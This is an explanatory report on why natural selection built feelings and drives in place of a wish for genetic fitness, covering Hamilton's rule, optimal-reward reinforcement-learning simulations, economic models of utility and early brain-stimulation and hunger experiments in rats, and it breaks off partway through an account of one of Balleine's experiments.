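# Feelings, goals and genes: why people stay loyal to their goals, and whether brains care about genetic replication

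## What natural selection favoured and what brains were given

Natural selection makes inherited traits more or less common depending on how well the organisms that carry them, and those organisms' relatives, reproduce. It shaped the human brain as it shaped the rest of the body, favouring the spread of genes. But people seem to want other things, such as food, warmth, sex, company, respect and their children's safety. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over how to describe this gap. One recurring idea is that feelings such as hunger, fear and love supply people's goals and keep people loyal to them. Another is that brains do not care about genetic replication as such, only about things that used to bring it about.

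### Genes, relatives and Hamilton's rule

Genes come in variants, which parents pass to their offspring with occasional copying errors. Most errors that have any effect are harmful. Occasionally one changes the body or brain so that its carriers leave more offspring, and the new variant becomes more common in the next generation. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe this as feedback in which designs that cause their own reproduction accumulate without foresight. They argue that, apart from luck, an inherited feature can spread only by making its bearer or its bearer's relatives more likely to have offspring. Relatives count because they tend to carry the same feature.

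In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when helping a relative pays in this sense. Selection favours a helpful act if

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the act costs the helper, *b* is the number of extra offspring it brings the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between them.

Suppose a rare genetic variant makes a woman more likely to help her full sister. As a result of the help, she has one fewer child and her sister has three more. Each parent passes on any given variant with a probability of one half, so if the woman carries the variant, there is one chance in two that her sister inherited it too. So *r* = 0.5, and *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she forgoes. The variant spreads, even though the woman has fewer children. If she did the same for a half-sister (*r* = 0.25), *rb* would be 0.75 and the variant would decline. A cousin (*r*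 = 0.125) would have to gain more than eight children for the variant to spread.

Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient of a kindness is than an average member of the population to carry a particular gene variant. A random stranger is no more likely than average to carry it. All humans share more than 99 per cent of their genes, but this does not lead selection to favour kindness to everyone, because a variant that everyone already has cannot become more common.

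Inclusive fitness turns the same reasoning into a score for an individual. It starts with the organism's own offspring, removes the part due to help or harm from particular neighbours, and adds the organism's effects on its relatives' offspring, each multiplied by *r*. Without the removal, the same offspring would count twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate this error with full siblings. If a helper gets credit both for the help it gives and for the help its equally helpful siblings give back, the condition for helping to spread wrongly becomes *b* > *c*. A benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1 meet that condition, so helping should spread. The correct calculation gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than the cost, so helping dies out.

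Theorists still argue about how far this generalises. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Birch (2017) grants critics that a score for individuals makes sense only if the effects of different helpers simply add up, which is rarely exactly true. He thinks this assumption is close enough when selection works through small changes, as it probably does when complex organs evolve. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) doubts that one figure for cost and one for benefit can capture real cooperation. He welcomes the extra terms that van Veelen (2025) adds in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* for effects that don't simply add up. The dispute makes little difference to the question of what people want, because all sides are describing changes in how common genes are, and those changes happen in microbes too.

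The vocabulary does cause confusion, though. Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear "as if" designed to maximise their fitness. When they describe a young animal that has a "change of heart" about leaving its birthplace, they immediately add that the human language is only a device. Other writers, or their readers, are less careful. Tooby (2023) points out in *On The False Allure of Group Selection* that, by the biologists' definition, a loving and self-sacrificing mother is acting "selfishly", because her sacrifices help copies of her own genes. That definition describes the consequences for her genes and not her motive, which as far as anyone can tell is love for the child.

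### The taste for sugar

Biologists deal with this by separating two kinds of explanation, as the zoologist Ernst Mayr made standard in the 1960s. An ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured a trait, and a proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) insist that a full account of a behaviour needs both. Some biologists think Mayr drew the line too sharply, since what organisms do can alter the conditions under which they later evolve. Even so, the rival camps agree that the two kinds of explanation should not be confused, according to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on why people reward cooperators and punish cheats at their own expense.

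The taste for sugar shows the difference. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, give the usual ultimate explanation, which is that sugar carries calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so sweetness was a good sign of food worth eating. Apart from honey, people had no highly concentrated source of sweetness until recently. An ancestor who liked ripe fruit ate better than one who was indifferent to it, and on average left more descendants.

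The proximate explanation for why people like sweetness is that sugars touch receptor cells in the mouth, the cells send a signal to the brain, and the result is pleasant. This explanation doesn't involve calories or descendants. Newborn babies already show contentment at a sweet taste, before they know anything about either. The mechanism makes people want the sweet thing itself.

Reed and McDaniel report that the preference for sweetness rises when less glucose is available in the blood, so it responds somewhat to need. The preference also fades during adolescence and varies a good deal between people. Some like a drink more the sweeter it gets, others only up to a point, and a very few cannot taste table sugar as sweet.

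The end of sugar rationing in Britain was something like a test of what this taste does once sugar is easy to get. The government rationed sugar from 1940 until September 1953 and lifted the restrictions in stages. Using household survey data, Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, puts intake at about 41 grams a day in the first three months of 1953. It rose to about 63 grams by the third quarter, after sweets had come off the ration and the sugar allowance had gone up, and to about 72 after full abolition. Limited supply had been holding consumption down, and people ate more each time the limits were eased. Decades later, *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, a 2025 twin study, cites figures suggesting that still only 9 per cent of British children and 19 per cent of adults keep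 to the recommended limit for free sugars.

Writers on evolution often call this a "mismatch", meaning that a mechanism that suited ancestral conditions misfires in modern ones. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, treats sweetness this way and names obesity and diabetes as results. In *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a rate of cardiovascular disease about 20 per cent lower among people who had spent their time in the womb and their first year or two under rationing than among people conceived after it ended. Cirillo was criticising a different study, which credits low sugar intake under the same rationing with lower rates of cancer, but one of the objections also applies to heart disease: other foods came off the ration in the same period, so sugar may not explain the difference. Even if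 it does, heart disease mostly strikes after people have finished having children, so it need not reduce their inclusive fitness by much.

Artificial sweeteners taste sweet and supply almost no energy, and people buy them for that reason. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous, and Reed and McDaniel note that it accounts for a large share of accidental fatal poisonings in dogs. In both cases, the animal follows a cue (a detectable sign that used to go with a benefit) even though the benefit is now missing.

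### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides turned this observation into a general statement about living things: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation here is a mechanism that selection built because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and executing it means running it. These inherited mechanisms produce people's behaviour today, and selection cannot adjust a particular person's behaviour to suit the occasion. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They think it is a bad question to ask how this increases her fitness. It is better to ask what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how that mechanism helped people who lived when salt was scarce.

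They were arguing against a view that many readers had taken from the sociobiology of the 1970s. Writing in Discover, the psychologist Steven Pinker recalls its slogans that the brain is a fitness maximiser and that people strive to spread their genes. In another essay, quoted by Farnam Street, Pinker argues that warm feelings towards likely kin evolved because genes that encouraged them benefited copies of themselves in those kin. This does not mean that people love their relatives out of an unconscious desire to perpetuate their genes.

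The slogan about adaptation-executers is a weaker claim than people sometimes suppose. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some mechanisms pursue goals, and give "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples. They also accept that behaviour often serves fitness, but deny that anything beyond the mechanisms steers it towards fitness.

A system can both execute instructions and pursue a goal. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it is playing to win, so one could object that organisms likewise maximise their fitness by executing adaptations. But a chess program contains a score for how good a position is, and it picks moves by comparing scores. Whether a brain contains anything comparable for inclusive fitness is a factual question, and the fact that selection built the brain does not answer it.

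### Feelings, drives, desires and goals

Everyday language uses "want" for several different things, and a good part of the disagreement in this field comes from sliding between them.

In this report, a feeling is a conscious state that is pleasant or unpleasant. A drive is an inborn mechanism that pushes behaviour towards some outcome, and it may operate without any feeling. The drive to breathe, for example, keeps working through dreamless sleep, when presumably nothing is felt, but anyone who holds their breath for a minute will also have a very unpleasant feeling.

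A reward signal is the internal signal a learning system uses to determine which outcomes to repeat. When a child finds that red berries are sweet and goes back to the same bush, some signal in the child's brain has strengthened the habit. The sweet taste was also pleasant, and the pleasure may have been that signal. This would need to be shown, because a creature that feels nothing could in principle learn in the same way.

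Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep returning to that thought. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the answers into theories that tie desire to action, to pleasure, or to learning from reward. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that one common account defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, and requires no particular feeling. If pleasure is instead the essence of desire, then it is close to true by definition that feelings give people their desires, and no experiment could show otherwise. If desire can exist without feeling, the claim is more interesting and could turn out to be false.

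Goals can also be instrumental or final. If Nora wants tea for its own sake and fills the kettle only to make it, tea is a final goal and filling the kettle is an instrumental one. The same behaviour can serve different final goals. One man may want a son because he longs to bring up a child, another because he needs an heir to keep the farm. Both will pass on their genes if they succeed, but neither has genetic replication as his final goal. Genetic replication would be a man's final goal only if he wanted more copies of his genes for their own sake.

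### Two claims

The claim is that feelings give people their goals and also keep them loyal to those goals. Being loyal to a goal here means continuing to pursue it when that requires sacrifice, when circumstances change, or when one could drop it. Either part of the claim could be true without the other. For example, hunger might give someone the goal of eating, while habit or a promise keeps them on a diet they no longer enjoy.

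The claim about genes is that no part of the brain aims at genetic replication as such.

People often claim both that feelings give us our goals and keep us loyal to them, and that brains do not care about genetic replication, as if the first claim explained the second. Neither implies the other. If people's goals came from habit, imitation and drives they never felt, if their feelings were a by-product with no effect, and if none of their goals concerned genes, the claim about genes would be true and the claim about feelings false. If people instead felt satisfied whenever they learned that another copy of their genes existed, felt pain when the number fell, and arranged their lives accordingly, feelings would give them their goals and keep them loyal, but genetic replication would be chief among those goals. The definition of a feeling does not rule such people out. If they do not exist,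 it is because of how selection actually worked, and theory and simulation are needed to explain why it did not build creatures that seek fitness directly.

The claim about genes also has a weak form, that most people lack the aim of replicating their genes, and a strong form, that nobody could have it. Tooby and Cosmides make both kinds of claim. They write that none of our evolved mechanisms "has fitness-maximization as a mentally represented goal", which is a factual claim about human beings, though more sweeping than the weak form needs. They also say that goals such as "maximize your fitness" are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system", and they list biologists who take a somewhat contrary view.

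The second statement gives the strong form less support than it seems to. Perhaps no brain could work out which of its options would maximise its inclusive fitness over a lifetime, but people have plenty of goals they don't know how to maximise. A person can want to be famous without being able to calculate which life would make them most famous, and someone who has read about genes can at least conceive of wanting more copies of their own. A single person who sincerely wanted that for its own sake would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Nor would they refute the idea that evolution put no such aim into the brain, since they might have picked it up from a book.

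The writer Katja Grace retells a story in which natural selection gave people "a system of suggestive urges" rather than a "deep-seated loyalty to genetic fitness". These urges, namely hungers, fears, loves and lusts, together led to children in prehistoric times and do so less reliably now. Grace questions part of this story, for reasons discussed later. The image is a good one, but "suggestive" understates urges such as a mother's love for her child, which is usually harder to decline than a suggestion. People may have no loyalty to genetic fitness, but they do seem to have strong loyalties to some of the things their urges point them towards. According to the claim about feelings, the urges themselves make those loyalties last.

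## Theory and simulation: why selection would build drives instead of a wish for fitness

People do not live like creatures that care only about their inclusive fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes such creatures. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would give up sweets once sweets did more harm than good. They would have no interest in sex with contraception. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but a grandmother who became too ill to be worth feeding would kill herself.

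Selection favours whatever spreads genes, so it seems odd that it didn't give people a wish to spread them. The usual explanations, some of which explain less than they seem to, are that individuals can't observe their fitness, that effects on fitness appear too late and too rarely to learn from, that nobody could work out how to act on such a wish, and that our ancestors had no concept of a gene.

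### Why fitness is hard to aim at

Nobody can see or feel their own inclusive fitness. Some of the facts are hidden. A man may not know which children are his, for example. Even a complete record of births wouldn't be enough, because inclusive fitness includes the extra children a woman's sister has as a result of her help. To count them, she would have to know how many children her sister would have had without it. Tooby and Cosmides make a related point about Hamilton's rule. The rule defines success in helping relatives, but an animal often can't achieve that success without information it has to get from cues, such as which of its neighbours are relatives.

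People could still aim at fitness, because they can want things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death. But they can't learn by trial and error how to get something if they never find out whether they got it.

Births are at least visible, so a creature might learn from them, but they are rare. A woman who has five children over 25 years and eats about a thousand meals a year eats about 5,000 meals for every birth. Suppose she can gather food in two ways, and the better way gives her a tenth more of whatever she is counting, whether meals or births.

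If she counts births, the better method gives her 5.5 children on average instead of 5. That difference is small compared with the variation due to luck, since if births come at random, the standard deviation is about √5, or 2.2 children. She would have to live about 170 lives with each method for the difference to be twice its standard error. If she instead counts the meals that fill her, and the better method raises her success rate from 50 to 55 per cent, she needs about 800 meals with each, which takes a little over a year and a half.

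A mother would also find it hard to work out which of her actions had which effect. Between conception and birth she eats about 750 meals and does thousands of other things, any of which might have helped or harmed the baby.

Selection can use births in a way that one person can't, because it works on thousands of lives over many generations. An average of half a child more per life is a very large advantage at that scale. If people who enjoy a full stomach have more children, the enjoyment spreads, and their descendants can then learn from every meal. Yudkowsky points out that the reward for eating closely follows the behaviour, although a long chain of events connects eating to reproduction.

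The computability argument is that the goal "maximise your fitness" doesn't specify what to do next. Even if a person had only two options each day, a year would contain 2³⁶⁵ possible sequences of choices, or about 10¹¹⁰, and any of them might affect births decades later. Tooby and Cosmides argue that general-purpose mechanisms are too weak for most of what people do, and that animals get by with specialised ones. For example, a herring gull chick pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, which makes the parent bring up food. The chick starves if either bird fails to do its part, but neither needs to work out anything about reproduction.

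The computability argument shows that a fitness-seeker would need shortcuts, but not that it would have to value them for their own sake. A person could treat "eat when you can" as a rule of thumb for having more descendants, and drop it when it stopped working. Someone who valued sweetness only as a sign of calories would have no reason to buy artificial sweeteners. So the argument doesn't explain why creatures end up with final goals that can diverge from fitness.

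Yudkowsky offers a historical explanation. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals were learning from rewards such as the taste of fat. When animals evolved brains that could plan ahead, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed. This was a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with the single aim of fitness and the knowledge needed to achieve it. A human engineer might make that replacement all at once, but selection has to work through small changes. Yudkowsky accepts that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle, but Tooby and Cosmides do not concede this.

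The historical explanation is incomplete, though. Our ancestors' lack of the concept of a gene explains why people aren't born wanting genetic replication as such. But our ancestors presumably knew about children and grandchildren, so selection could still have favoured an overriding wish for as many descendants as possible. The arguments about feedback and computation are needed to explain why people don't have that overriding wish, and researchers can use simulations to test whether those arguments are sufficient.

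### The optimal reward framework

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer normally decides what earns reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards would be best if the aim were evolutionary success. Their answer takes the form of a definition:

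*r*⋆ = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a reward function, a rule that sets how much reward the agent gets in each situation. The history *h* is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns with that reward function, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness it achieves in that life. E is the average over the environments the agent might face and over luck within each one. "Arg max" means the choice of *r* that makes this average largest, so the best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness for a particular kind of learner and range of environments.

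During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that earns reward, but it has no information about *F*. An outer search compares whole lives under different reward functions and keeps the function that gives the highest fitness. Selection does something like this outer search. The reward function can include what stays the same across environments, such as the value of food, while the agent has to learn where the food is.

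One of the available reward functions rewards the agent directly for fitness. By definition, the best reward function does at least as well as this one. Experiments can show whether another function does better, by how much, and what it rewards.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

An earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), has the simplest example. An agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking earns no points, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step.

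The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst. Many of them beat the best function that rewarded only fitness, and all of those gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. This penalty worked best at 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. With some other functions, the agents avoided thirst so diligently that they ate too little.

A perfect reasoner would treat water purely as a means to food. These agents did better with a direct aversion to thirst, because they didn't have to discover from scratch that drinking eventually helps them get food. Drinking, a means to fitness, had become a goal in itself.

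The 2010 paper uses the same grid for an experiment with two boxes, each in a different corner. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step. The agent can eat the food during that step, after which the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds a point of fitness. The researchers compared 54,000 reward functions, averaging over 200 sampled environments.

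When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave an agent 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, depending on whether one box or both were open. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, whether or not the agent went on to eat. Agents with this function got more food than agents with the best function that rewarded only eating. The agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The others ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, which was more efficient because the walk took fewer than ten steps on average, and a box took ten to close.

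In another version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Nothing an agent did in that half could add to its fitness. With the best reward function it opened boxes anyway, because being hungry with a half-open box carried a smaller penalty (−0.01) than other hungry states (−0.05). When food appeared, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. Singh and colleagues compare the early box-opening to childhood play. As with thirst, agents could overdo it. Under some reward functions, they kept both boxes open even more of the time and missed meals as a result.

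The other experiment in the 2010 paper gave a much larger difference. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor always has a worm at the end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. The best reward function rewarded eating, but put almost seven times as much weight on doing things the bird hadn't done recently.

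| What the bird was rewarded for | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing what it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random, so something besides its goal was going wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that curiosity is nearly 400 times as good as a fitness goal. The bird had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, and its model of the world kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before. It also got stuck because it always followed its model and never tried anything at random, and a reward for novelty got it moving again.

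In all three experiments, fitness is also much easier to detect than it is in nature. An agent gets a fitness point as soon as it eats (or, in the thirst experiment, stops being hungry), and it can get hundreds in a lifetime. Real animals that tried to learn from births would be much worse off. The easier detection favors the fitness goal, but the experiments also put that goal at a disadvantage, because the agents begin life knowing nothing and can't ask anyone.

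### Why the learner's limits matter

Jonathan Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) examines when it helps to give an agent a reward that differs from the final goal. The goal here is a human designer's instead of fitness, but the mathematics is the same. A designer who wants a chess program to win might also reward it for taking the opponent's queen, because wins are too rare for the program to learn much from them.

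Sorg's central claim is that giving an agent a reward that differs from its designer's goal helps only because the agent is limited. If the agent could always find the best behaviour for any reward function, no reward would work better than the designer's own goal.

To test this, Sorg put the bird back in its corridors, let it see the worm from anywhere, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead to reach the worm and eat it. A bird that couldn't plan acted at random whatever its rewards were, while one that could plan eight steps ahead did as well with a reward for eating alone as with any other. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as being able to plan at least two more steps ahead.

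Sorg also returned to the version where the bird can't see the worm, and included a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked. This bird needed no reward for novelty. It got about 115 worms per thousand steps when rewarded only for eating. The forgetful bird got about 75 with the best reward function and fewer than one with a reward for eating alone. So the drive for novelty made up for much, but not all, of the bad memory.

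Which drive helps depends on the kind of limit an agent has. In one of Sorg's environments, the shortest way to the food leads through a dark room where the agent can't tell which of two squares it is on. Agents rewarded only for food kept entering the room and coming out on the side where they had entered. The best reward function heavily penalised going where the agent's predictions tended to fail, which Sorg likens to anxiety. Agents with this function took the long way round and ate more than six times as often. The same function also worked well in a different environment, where a fan blew agents off course. An aversion to the unpredictable is useful in many environments, as an inherited drive should be.

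A short life is also a limit, and it can reverse which rewards work best. Sorg built a world in which an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes a long time to learn. An agent with between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps to live could learn to fish, but not soon enough to benefit from it. The best reward function for these lifetimes made worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it did the opposite. Agents that had the designer's own preferences didn't take up fishing unless they had at least about 40,000 steps to live.

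So drives don't have to match what selection favours, even roughly. A creature can do better by strongly disliking something that is good for its fitness, if trying to get it would waste too much of its life.

The case for drives therefore depends on how limited our ancestors were as planners. They were probably very limited, since nobody can plan a lifetime of reproduction the way Sorg's bird can plan eight steps to a worm. The simulations don't test this judgement about people, because they take the agent's limits as given.

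### Three models from economics

Economists, who describe choices with a utility function, came to similar conclusions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Arthur Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) asks why selection would produce one instead of just building in a response to each situation, as with the gull chick.

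Robson's answer is that new situations often have familiar outcomes. A forager might arrive in a valley full of trees that none of her ancestors ever saw. Selection can't have prepared her to choose the right tree. But each tree will give her no fruit, a little or a lot, and selection has had plenty of time to match the value she places on each amount to its average effect on the number of offspring. If she keeps track of how often each tree gives each amount and goes where the average value is highest, she will do well in any valley, even if she doesn't know that fruit has anything to do with children.

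In this model the values are accurate, so the utility of a meal matches what it is worth in offspring. In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explain why accurate values may not be best. Singh and colleagues quote their argument that a person who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by aiming only to have as many descendants as possible than by also valuing eating and sex. But for people without that understanding, it is useful to value such intermediate things directly.

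Sorg summarises one of their examples, in which many people remain afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and a mistake can be fatal. Suppose that people who feel certain a snake is harmless are wrong once in 200 times, and that being wrong means having two fewer future children on average. Stepping over the snake then lowers a person's expected number of children by 0.01, while walking around it might lower that number by 0.001. Someone who cared only about having descendants would walk around the snake if they knew the true error rate. If they trusted their own certainty instead, they would step over it unless fear made them walk around.

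Selection could have got the same result by leaving people's aims unchanged and giving them an exaggerated belief about the danger. It can be hard to tell a distorted preference from a distorted belief by behaviour alone. But if people stay afraid of a snake they sincerely believe is harmless, that suggests selection changed the motive in this case.

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) is about how the strength of a feeling should depend on success. They assume that happiness has a highest and a lowest level, and that people can't tell options apart if the difference in happiness is too small. Given these limits, happiness is most useful when it is sensitive to differences in success within the range where a person's choices currently matter.

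Suppose a hunter can feel ten different levels of satisfaction. If those levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 kilograms of meat a week, a valley that yields 12 kilograms feels the same as one that yields 18, and the hunter can't learn which is better. If they cover only the range from 10 to 20 kilograms, the hunter can feel the difference each extra kilogram makes. But if the herds return and catches rise to between 40 and 50 kilograms, the hunter is completely satisfied every week and again can't learn which valley is better. The scale has to move up, and then 18 kilograms, which used to feel very good, feels very bad.

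In Rayo and Becker's model, the best arrangement is for happiness to jump from its lowest level to its highest when a person passes a benchmark. The benchmark shifts with what the person has achieved before and what similar people are achieving now, because both help to predict what is possible. This would explain why people get used to good fortune and why they compare themselves with their neighbours. If happiness tracked inclusive fitness instead, there would be no reason for the satisfaction of having a living child to fade, because the child counts for as much in the second year as in the first.

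The model has happiness in its title, but its mathematics would apply equally well to an internal signal that nobody felt. The same is true of the simulations, where words like "unpleasant" describe numerical reward signals. These models support the claim that selection would build drives, but they don't explain why some drives come with conscious feelings, or whether the feelings do anything that the signals alone would not.

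### Letting rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions and scored each one to find the best. Natural selection has no such scoring procedure, and neither does the simulation in Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024). Its agents move around a flat arena and eat to gain energy. An agent with plenty of energy is more likely to have a child, and one that is old or short of energy is more likely to die. Each child inherits two numbers from its single parent, with small random changes. One sets how rewarding food is, and the other sets how rewarding it is to move. Children inherit none of what their parents learned.

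The simulation began with 50 agents that were almost indifferent to both food and movement. In each of five runs, which lasted 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food became positive, mostly above 4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. This happened without anyone programming in that food was good, because agents that liked food learned to find it and so had more children.

The reward for movement was less predictable. Movement uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a mild dislike of it, like fatigue. This happened in three of the five runs, but in the other two, agents evolved a strong liking for movement, even though it made them waste energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this liking helps newborns, which have not yet found food and need a reason to explore. If so, the agents are left with the drive after it stops being useful, because they can't switch it off.

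The drives also depended on how hard life was. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long and evolved only a weak liking for food, presumably because they could survive by running into it by chance. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, agents usually evolved a dislike of movement. When there was also poor or poisonous food, the rewards for the less important foods were less stable than the reward for normal food. Selection seems to shape drives only loosely when they have little effect on fitness.

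Agents in this simulation could inherit only attitudes to food and movement, so none could have evolved a wish for descendants. The simulation shows that selection can produce drives without anyone designing them, but not whether drives would have outcompeted a wish for descendants if both could have evolved. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they used a systematic search instead of evolution. A better test than either would let both drives and a wish for descendants evolve, with births as the only measure of success.

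A single reward number may also be a poor model of an animal's drives. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that many bodily needs have lethal limits. For example, an animal that gets too cold will die however much food it has. They argue that a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk below a fixed limit may not be equivalent to maximising the average of any single reward. The best strategy for such a goal may be to choose at random which days to forage, whereas an agent that maximises a single reward never needs to randomise. This is a fair criticism of how the simulations represent drives, but it doesn't support the idea that animals pursue fitness instead, since fitness would also be a single quantity to maximise.

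The models show that drives can beat a fitness goal, for reasons that don't depend on anything specific to humans. Only experiments on actual brains can settle whether human brains work this way, because our brains might have evolved drives for some other reason, or have a reward system that only loosely resembles the ones in these programs.

### A creature that understood genetics

People are no longer as ignorant as the creatures in the models. A hypothetical geneticist wants only to make as many copies of her genes as possible, and she feels no hunger, fear or affection. Would she leave more descendants if she had those feelings?

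She avoids some problems her ancestors would have had. DNA tests tell her who her relatives are, and she can read in a book that food matters instead of needing 170 lives' worth of children to find out. Yudkowsky argues that an organism without hunger would eat as long as it knew it had to, in reply to people who object that it would starve. Similarly, knowing that exploring tends to bring unexpected benefits gives her a reason to explore even without curiosity.

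If her knowledge and reasoning were perfect, she would have no use for the drives. Samuelson and Swinkels say so explicitly, and Sorg's results with the bird that could plan eight steps ahead suggest the same. But knowing genetics falls far short of that. She knows Hamilton's rule but still has to guess *b* and *c* whenever her brother asks for a loan. When her hand touches a hot stove, she has no time to calculate. And as a baby, she had to feed long before she could learn any genetics. She would be better off with drives, at least in the first years of her life and in emergencies after that.

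All of this is compatible with the forager having both drives and a wish for fitness, which could take over when she can see that a drive would reduce her fitness. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward functions all kept a reward for eating, which counted as fitness there, and added other rewards. In a modern city, a forager with the ordinary human drives and a well-informed wish to spread her genes would presumably leave more descendants than one with the drives alone, because she would know that sweeteners don't nourish her and that contraceptives keep her from having children.

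This combination would have been less useful in the past, because a wish that can overrule the drives needs accurate beliefs to be useful. If wrongly overruling a drive reduces fitness ten times as much as rightly overruling it increases fitness, a person has to be right more than ten times out of eleven to benefit on average. A mother who wrongly concluded that her sick child was not worth feeding would have lost a child whom affection would have saved. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without detailed modern knowledge would have failed badly. For most of human history, then, selection may have favoured drives that reasoning could not easily overrule.

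Only in the last few generations have people had the knowledge that would make a wish for genetic fitness worth having, so selection has had almost no time to favor that wish. Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of natural selection might well produce true fitness-seekers.

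## Experiments and clinical cases: what happens to goals when feelings change

If feelings give people their goals, changing a feeling should change a goal. Researchers can't temporarily remove a person's love or shame, but they can make a rat thirsty or short of salt, block a chemical in its brain, or stimulate its brain with an electric current. They can also study people who have lost some of their feelings through brain damage. Most of this evidence suggests that goals depend on mechanisms that mark things as good or bad. It is much harder to establish whether those mechanisms have to involve conscious feeling, because a rat can't report what it feels, and an injury that dulls someone's feelings usually damages other things too.

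### Working for an electric current

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was giving brief shocks to the brain of a rat as it wandered about, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, and almost stopped when the current was off. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats an hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some chose stimulation so consistently that they starved.

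These rats had acquired a goal that met no bodily need and did not improve their fitness. This is roughly what the models of evolved reward predict, since learners in them pursue whatever triggers their reward signal.

Reports from human patients make it doubtful that the current felt wonderful, although many people assumed it did and the places where it worked became known as "pleasure centres". In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself through much of the day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The current gave her erotic sensations but also made her anxious. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggests in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that electrodes like this can produce a strong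 urge to continue, with perhaps little pleasure.

### Hunger and thirst

A gentler way to change an animal's feelings is to change what its body needs. In the 1980s and 1990s, Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues used this method to find out when a change in a rat's needs changes what it will work for.

In one of Balleine's experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Some then ate as much as they liked before a test in which the lever delivered nothing, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten those pellets while full.

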